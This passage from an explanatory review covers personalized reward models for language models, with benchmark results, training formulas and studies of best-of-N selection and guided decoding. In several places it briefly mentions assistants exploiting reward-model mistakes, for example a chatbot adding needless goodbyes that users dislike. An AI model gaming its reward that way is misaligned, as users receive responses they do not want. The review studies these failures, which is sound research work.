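In one example, a PRISM participant asks for music recommendations in one conversation and whether people are responsible for immoral actions in another. An analysis of the music request assigns 30 points to helpful, specific suggestions and 20 to correct facts. For the question about responsibility, it assigns 15 points to philosophical openness, which is not a separate criterion for the music request. But in both cases, most of the points go to helpfulness, accuracy and clear writing, which nearly everyone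 wants.

Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM in three stages. It first learned to imitate analyses written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for each new analysis:

reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct

"Correct" is 1 if the response the user chose got the higher score, and 0 otherwise. "Coverage" is a language-model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the analysis reflected the user's stated preferences. If the user hadn't stated any, a language model inferred them from past choices. For a correct prediction with a coverage of 0.6, the reward would be 1.3. In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually increased and the reward depended only on correctness.

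P-GenRM can also write several analyses for the same request and average their scores. Some analyses can use the past choices of similar users, whom it finds by sorting users into 50 groups.

### Results on Arena and PRISM

Zhang and colleagues tested all these methods except Barreto's on PersonalRewardBench, which contains Arena and PRISM pairs that language-model judges disagreed about. The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters.

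| Model | Uses information about the user | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | No | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| PAL | Yes | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| GPO | Yes | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | Yes | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuned reward model | No | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | Yes | 72.7% | 65.3% |
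| P-GenRM, average of 24 analyses | Yes | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The non-personalized fine-tuned model beat PAL, GPO and VPL by at least nine points on Arena and five on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier. The gaps don't mean that information about users is harmful, because the fine-tuned model learned from the unfiltered choices, while the personalized models had only the filtered benchmark, with 23 Arena users for training. It is hard to learn how tastes vary from so few people. Still, a developer with limited data may gain more from learning what users generally like than from using one of these personalized designs.

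The effect of user information is easier to isolate with SynthesizeMe, because the same model can run with and without it. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on Arena, SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter judge from 56.7% to 62.0%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter judge from 53.7% to 61.6%. On PRISM, the larger of these judges gained about three points and the smaller about two. The smallest judge tested hardly improved on either dataset.

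Most of the benefit for the largest judge came from the user's past choices. It scored 62.0% on Arena with past choices alone, and adding the persona didn't change that. With the persona alone it scored 53.7%, below the plain judge. The smaller 8-billion-parameter judge benefited from personas, particularly when it wrote them with instructions developed on the larger model.

SynthesizeMe also tended to improve stronger judges. It raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons using Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, usually by one to three points. Accuracy fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena, possibly because these models had already learned Arena visitors' general tastes from the site's public votes.

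Ryan and colleagues found that adding personas to fine-tuned reward models changed their results by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, all within the error bars. Personas may not have helped on Arena because only 4,169 of the 23,025 training pairs came with one. Most training users had made too few choices for SynthesizeMe to describe them. But on PRISM more than half of the training pairs had personas, and the results were no better.

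P-GenRM's lead is more convincing. At 8 billion parameters, it beat the non-personalized fine-tuned model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. At 70 billion, it led by 2.3 points on Arena and 2.8 on PRISM. Arena's test set is small, so 5.5 points is roughly 16 pairs. The PRISM lead is based on far more data and appears at both sizes.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from knowing the user. P-GenRM also differs from the fine-tuned model in its written reasoning, its training on o3's analyses and its reinforcement learning. When trained only to imitate o3, it scored 66.8% on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, so much of its final accuracy came from later training on people's choices. That training could have taught it general tastes as well as how to use a user's history. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version trained the same way without any history, which would separate these two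 effects.

When P-GenRM scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, six and eight points below its accuracy with the user's own choices. This is good evidence that P-GenRM relies on information specific to the user, and that the preferences of apparently similar users are a poor substitute.

Averaging 24 of P-GenRM's analyses, 16 based on the user's own choices and eight on similar users' choices, added about three points on each dataset. Averaging 32 analyses based only on the user's own choices did almost as well, so most of the gain probably comes from reducing randomness in the analyses. A judge given no information about the user might also improve by averaging many attempts.

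### Telling the model what the user wants

Instead of inferring tastes from past choices, a developer could give the model the missing context directly. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the problem into finding the right context and predicting the choice in that context. They show that the total error can't exceed the sum of two parts:

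total error ≤ error given the true context + change in the prediction caused by using the wrong context

For the student who asks about compound interest before an exam, suppose the page with a worked table should score 2 points above the short definition. A reward model given the information about the exam predicts a lead of 1.5, an error of 0.5. If it wrongly treats the user as an accountant, it predicts −1, an error of 3. Better context can remove the 2.5 points of error that come from misidentifying the user, but removing the other 0.5 requires a better reward model.

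Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the context determines which response is better, to test whether models use context properly. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the response about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales. Without the context, every model was right about half the time.

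An existing reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 87% accuracy when the context was a short criterion and 75% when it was a description of the user's situation. Further training on such examples raised accuracy to 98.5% and 96.2%, respectively. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time, so the examples were valid but easy.

The original model often ignored context that conflicted with its usual preferences. When the instructions asked for bad answers and higher ratings for poor responses, it still agreed with Arena voters 65% of the time. A model that followed the instructions would rarely have agreed with them, but the retrained model did so 52% of the time.

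Pitis and colleagues also tested real Arena votes, which had no recorded context, so they had GPT-4 guess the context from the request and the two responses. The guessed context raised the retrained model's accuracy on 1,000 votes only slightly, from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when they also showed GPT-4 the person's vote, but that isn't a realistic target, because a context written with knowledge of the vote can give away the answer.

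PRISM allows a better test because participants described themselves and their wishes before they rated anything. Zhang and colleagues gave o3 these descriptions for a sample of the data.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The participant's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| How much the participant values qualities such as factuality and creativity | 63.6% |
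| A persona that o3 inferred | 64.0% |
| How the participant wants an AI to respond | 64.2% |
| The last three together | 66.2% |

Each kind of information added one or two points, and the differences are too small to rank them reliably. The gains may be modest partly because people state wishes that most responses already meet. For example, one participant wanted an AI to be kind, respectful and truthful, which doesn't help much in predicting which of two polite and accurate answers they would choose. A statement about the particular request, such as "I have an exam tomorrow", could help more, but PRISM didn't collect such statements before each request.

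### How many choices does a model need?

With SynthesizeMe and a 70-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice a user had made, from 2 to 15 choices. Five choices were enough to beat the plain judge. However, Ryan and colleagues could include only people who had made enough choices, so each step up left fewer users in the test. Some of the rise may therefore reflect differences between frequent and occasional voters.

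P-GenRM's results on Arena show a much more abrupt pattern.

| Past choices per user | P-GenRM's accuracy on Arena |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes at least three choices to reveal a consistent pattern. That may be part of the explanation, but it is odd that a third choice would add eight points and a fourth nothing. The models were trained separately and the test set is small, so training differences or chance could account for some of the jump. With one or two past choices, P-GenRM did worse than the fine-tuned model that was given no information about the user. A service that used P-GenRM would therefore want a non-personalized model for new users.

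In simulations, the number of choices a model needs from a user depends on how complicated the user's tastes are. Barreto and colleagues created users who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as the length of a response or its number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new user, their model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. It did better with 30 choices, and versions of the model with enough features improved only slightly with more. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than guessing. Their predictions may have been based on the reasons people usually have for a choice, which would miss a rule about adverbs.

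Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make choices as five invented people, then write a profile of each from a sample of those choices. Their retrained model's average accuracy in predicting the choices was 53% without a profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 70% with one based on eight and 76% with one based on 32. With the true profiles, it reached 80%. One of the five had such unusual tastes that accuracy was 31% without a profile, but it rose to 76% with a profile based on 32 choices.

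A developer also has to decide how to collect data for the shared part of the model. Barreto and colleagues analyze how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on all users. If m people each give n choices, the variance of the measured error is:

variance = (variance within a person / n + variance between people) / m

Suppose the variance is 0.2 within a person and 0.02 between people, and the developer can collect 1,000 choices. The measured error would typically be off by 4.7 percentage points with 100 choices from each of ten people, and by 1.5 points with one choice from each of 1,000 people. More choices per person can't remove the uncertainty about how people differ, so the developer can measure the error more precisely by sampling more people. The model will still need several choices from each new user to learn that person's weights.

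### Why simulated users are easier

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the gains from personalization depended on how much users disagreed. They were largest on a simulated dataset in which users had opposite preferences for expertise, amount of information and style. In the only dataset with human choices, five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The majority's label already matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time, which left little room for personalization to improve predictions, and most methods performed about the same.

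GPO's results vary widely between tests. When Dong and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated users, GPO needed only 30 to 300 choices from a new user to perform nearly as well as a reward model trained on all of that user's data. On Arena and PRISM, where it had far less data to learn from, it was among the weakest methods. Even in simulations, it can predict poorly for users with rare tastes, as Zhao and colleagues found.

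Besides being perfectly consistent, simulated users often have tastes that take the form the model assumes. Barreto's simulated users choose by adding up weighted features, and the model represents users the same way, although it has to learn the features.

In a test without known features, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of human users and kept only pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. After 50 choices, their model matched or beat a non-personalized one in most cases. They expect a larger advantage with real people, because each of these reward models already averages many people's tastes. They may be right, but real people are also less consistent, which could reduce the advantage. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from fitting scores to individual people in PRISM and Community Alignment.

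### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) falls between studies of simulated choices and studies of real ones. It uses 2,830 real questions from an online question-and-answer site, each from a different person. These people had explained what they needed, and an existing dataset lists the points that a good answer should cover, based on each explanation. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one response that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark treats the first as the user's choice, although the user never saw either response.

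The reward models and judges received the question without the explanation or any information about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the responses. The best conventional reward model, InternLM2-7B, was right 66% to 75% of the time.

These scores are well above chance because many of the personal needs are things most people would want. For example, one person asked about a problem at work, and one of their needs was communication with a supervisor. The chosen response suggested a structured conversation, while the rejected one covered only technical matters. A model can guess that the chosen response is more useful without knowing who asked.

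The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Ma and colleagues describe both as high quality, which is fair, but a general reward model could still detect the gap.

Simple programs given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", could distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time after training on similar pairs. But the reward models probably relied mostly on content, because the accuracy of six of them changed by no more than about two points when another language model reworded all the responses.

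Given the hidden list of points, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time, so the list contained almost all the information needed to predict these choices. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the same list had determined how the responses were written. Real users' choices also depend on things they don't mention.

A reward model in use wouldn't have the list, but it might have the person's earlier questions. Ma and colleagues added up to ten of these, with their explanations, to the prompt, and general reward models became less accurate. This is probably because the models had never been trained on such material, and because an earlier question about cameras is only indirect evidence of what someone needs from an answer about a difficult boss.

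The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the earlier questions into a list of points the user would probably want covered. With this list instead of the raw history, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no user information. The user-memory judge for planning conversations also did better with a summary than with raw past ratings.

Training reward models with user profiles helped less consistently. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on Arena data, each with and without a written user profile, and tested them on the three topics. For models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the profile improved 12 of the 15 results, by up to 7 points. For those built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it improved only 5 of 15, and the standard Bradley-Terry version was more accurate without it on every topic. Without a profile, that version's accuracy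 was 69% to 71%, higher than almost every result from the larger model with a profile.

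## Does predicting a user's choices better lead to responses that suit the user better?

Making a reward model better at ranking recorded responses does not reliably make an assistant's new responses suit the user better. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on Arena votes predicted which of nine trained assistants visitors liked, but this result concerns visitors in general, not individual users. The evidence on personalized responses is weaker, and most of it comes from word counts or language-model judges instead of the users themselves.

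### Selecting and training

Developers can use a reward model's scores to train an assistant or to pick one of N responses to show the user, which researchers call best-of-N. Accuracy on recorded pairs may not carry over to either use. Recorded pairs often come from two different AI models, while candidates from one assistant tend to be more alike and harder to rank. Picking the highest-scoring candidate also favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose one response in 20 contains a needless goodbye, like those from Meta's chatbot after training on hearts. The user dislikes these goodbyes, but the reward model scores responses containing them above all others. If it ranks all other pairs correctly, its accuracy on random pairs is about 90%, because fewer than one pair in ten sets a response with a goodbye against one without. But 16 candidates have a 56% chance of including at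 least one goodbye, which the reward model will then pick. With 64 candidates, the chance is 96%. Training on the same scores can make goodbyes more common.

### Pref-LaMP

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested another use, guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each word as the assistant writes it. They considered it too expensive to train a separate assistant for every user, and best-of-N too slow. An assistant writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and guided decoding gives each likely next token a total:

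total = log(assistant's probability for the token) + λ × reward model's score

The number λ sets how much influence the reward model has, and the assistant writes the token with the highest total. Rezk and colleagues added up these totals over each recorded response and measured how often the preferred response had the higher sum, which they call policy accuracy.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between this measure and ordinary accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on a dataset of summaries, depending on the size of the assistant, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. A tau of 0.08 means the two measures agree on the order of only 54% of pairs.

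On the summaries, MPU, which fits a small network to each user, had an ordinary accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%. Using the assistant's own probabilities, with no reward model, gave a higher policy accuracy of 62% to 65%. LoRE, which gives each user a weighted mix of shared scores, had an ordinary accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. The correlations are rough because only eight methods had both measures. The PRISM test also used one pair from each of 139 users, so a policy accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about eight points either way.

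Policy accuracy still depends on responses that somebody else wrote. To test responses the assistant writes itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred title for an abstract is the one its author wrote, and the rejected title comes from a similar paper. The assistant writes a title for the abstract, and ROUGE-1 scores how much its wording overlaps with the author's title, from 0 to 100. The table shows results for an assistant with 7 billion parameters.

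| Method | Reward model's accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | – | 45.5 |
| Non-personalized reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg, a variant of MPU | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| LoRE-Alt, LoRE with a different training schedule | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples of the author's preferences in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples of the author's preferences in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

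The non-personalized reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRE, but the resulting titles were equally close to the authors' own. With a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, these two and MPU-Avg all scored 45.5. This suggests that the differences between the reward models hardly affected the assistant's wording. LoRE-Alt and VPL did worse on average, but their results varied widely between training runs.

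Showing the assistant examples that included the author's past titles worked best when the assistant had 3 or 7 billion parameters. With half a billion, it worked slightly worse than showing no examples, so a small assistant may not be able to use them.

The reward models' own scores were useless for judging the new titles. The non-personalized model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point.

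Word overlap is a limited measure. If an author's title is "Faster Training for Speech Recognition", the title "Speech Recognition with Less Data" scores 40 although it describes a different paper, while "Speeding Up How Speech Recognizers Learn" scores 18 although it means much the same. A second measure, based on meaning, gave similar results, with scores of 70.8 for both the non-personalized model and LoRE and 72.2 with retrieved examples. But both measures score a title by its resemblance to what the author wrote, and the author might have liked another title just as much. Past titles also contain the vocabulary of the author's field, which could raise a generated title's overlap without making it more appealing.

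The preference pairs have a weakness too. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a reward model can often score it lower for not fitting the abstract, without any information about the author's taste. That may be why the non-personalized model did so well on these pairs.

### Six reward models on Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion, that a reward model's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts how well it selects responses and trains an assistant. They tested six general reward models with a small assistant, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used each one to pick the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train the assistant. A larger language model then scored the responses by how well they covered the hidden list of points each person needed. The assistant averaged 0.136 without a reward model.

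| Reward model | Average accuracy | Score after selection | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Of the six reward models, the most accurate ranked first for both selection and training, but the least accurate ranked second for both. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. A random ordering of the models would give a correlation at least that high about a third of the time for selection and a quarter of the time for training.

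Ma and colleagues put more weight on measures that mainly reward getting the top of the ranking right. On these measures, the benchmark did much better than the Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench, largely because one reward model came first. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each model's accuracy over roughly a thousand pairs, not for a correlation across six models.

The training results were erratic. Training with two of the reward models lowered the assistant's average score. After training with Skywork-V2-8B, the assistant scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. Ma and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for moving far from the original assistant, which may have made such failures more likely. None of the reward models received information about the user, so the experiment doesn't test whether personalizing them improves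 responses.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Both found a weak relationship between accuracy and response quality across a handful of methods, and Ma and colleagues' argument depends on the top-ranked methods. The remaining differences could come from how the researchers used the scores, what they counted as a good response and which reward models they compared.

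Most reward models learn from complete responses, but guided decoding uses them to score unfinished text. This mismatch can't fully explain the poor results on Pref-LaMP, because GenARM, a reward model designed to score text token by token, did no better than the others.

Ma and colleagues' judge used the same lists of points that had determined the right answers in their benchmark, so its scores are more likely to correlate with that benchmark than with Arena or PRISM. Rezk and colleagues instead compared the assistant's wording with an author's, so a response could score poorly even if it covered everything the person needed.

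A later experiment by three of the researchers behind Personalized RewardBench suggests that the choice of measure matters. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had four general reward models pick the best of 64 responses, this time scoring the picks by word overlap with a reference text for each user. Always picking the response closest to the reference would give the largest possible gain over a single response. The best general reward model achieved at most 23% of that gain on any of nine datasets.

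On the three datasets of long answers, whose reference answers came from Personalized RewardBench, selection did no better than taking a single response. Selection had improved coverage of each person's points in the earlier experiment, but here it didn't bring the wording closer to the reference answers. The two experiments also used different assistants, so the change in measure may not be the only reason their results differed.

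The same paper tested six personalized reward models on explanations of why a product or place would suit someone. Several picked responses much closer to the reference than a generic judge did. On Amazon products, for example, GPO's picks scored 0.269 and the judge's 0.203, on a scale from 0 to 1. But replacing each user's information with somebody else's changed the trained models' scores by at most 0.0008. They had learned what a good explanation generally looks like and gained almost nothing from the user's information. Ma and colleagues attribute this to all the candidates already being personalized, because the assistant had seen the user's profile before writing them.

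A reward model's accuracy can predict how well it selects responses when the models compared vary more and the tasks have clearer answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models on general tasks, including mathematics and coding. Their accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked as the best of 16. However, in experiments that used 17 reward models to train assistants, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced similarly good assistants. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse assistants because they came from a different line of AI models than the assistant they were training.

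### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which pairwise accuracy ignores. In a simplified version of the procedure, each response gets a push:

push = response's probability × (its score − average score)

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write responses A, B and C, and the user likes A best and C least.

| Response | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
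|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.2 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The less accurate one reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 67%. Yet the push towards A is 0.2 with the less accurate model and only 0.003 with the accurate one. One training step of the same size raises the chance of writing A from 33.3% to 40.3% with the less accurate model, but only to 33.4% with the accurate one.

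In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training with a reward model can be slow, however accurate the model is, if its scores vary little across the responses the assistant is likely to write. Other things being equal, the minimum training time for a given improvement grows in proportion to 1 / variance^(1/3), where the variance is that of those scores. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes that minimum ten times as long.

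Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 60 would solve the problem in the example. In their experiments, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale, so a low variance meant that a model scored the assistant's usual responses close together on that scale. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true preferences and trained an assistant with 2.8 billion parameters. A perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 improved the assistant more slowly than one with a variance of 0.63 that correctly ranked 66% of pairs of the assistant's own responses.

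The experiment used a perfectly accurate model built to have low variance, so it shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. Accuracy still matters over longer training. With an inaccurate reward model, the true score stops rising sooner and can eventually fall, because the assistant learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

The experiment also shows that accuracy on recorded pairs can be misleading. One reward model, trained only on responses from an existing dataset, correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the assistant it was about to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training assistants. A reward model that separates one assistant's responses well may give another assistant's responses nearly equal scores, so a developer should measure accuracy on the assistant's own responses and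 repeat the test when the assistant changes.

Small gaps in reward don't weaken selection. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, even if that candidate leads by only 0.01. This matters for personalization because information about a user may reverse a close call without creating a large gap. If it turns a 0.02 lead for B into a 0.02 lead for A, the reversal counts fully toward accuracy and selection shows the user a different response, but a model trained on these rewards barely changes.

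### When people judge the responses

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people judged responses selected for them. The method, PReF, gives each user weights on a shared set of features, much like Barreto and colleagues' design. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 15 requests, and PReF learned their weights from these choices. They then compared GPT-4o's default response with one PReF had picked for them on 15 further requests.

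The personalized responses won 67% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some participants preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the features, such as length, formality and humor, may have missed what some people cared about.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting each person's choices. PReF chose among candidates that GPT-4o had made by revising its default response in various styles. The volunteers may have preferred the chosen response because it had been revised, or because most people like its style, rather than because it matched their individual preferences. Choosing from the same candidates with a non-personalized reward model, or with another volunteer's weights, would have tested this. The volunteers also judged answers to requests they hadn't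 written.

Other studies use language models to judge the responses. Zhang and colleagues trained an assistant with P-GenRM's scores and had three language models rate how well its responses suited each user. Such ratings can be too high, as they were in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. Annotators in that study rated 54.6% of the tailored responses no better than generic ones, even though the AI models had received only facts about the user that most annotators considered relevant to the request. The users themselves may have liked the tailored responses more than the annotators did.
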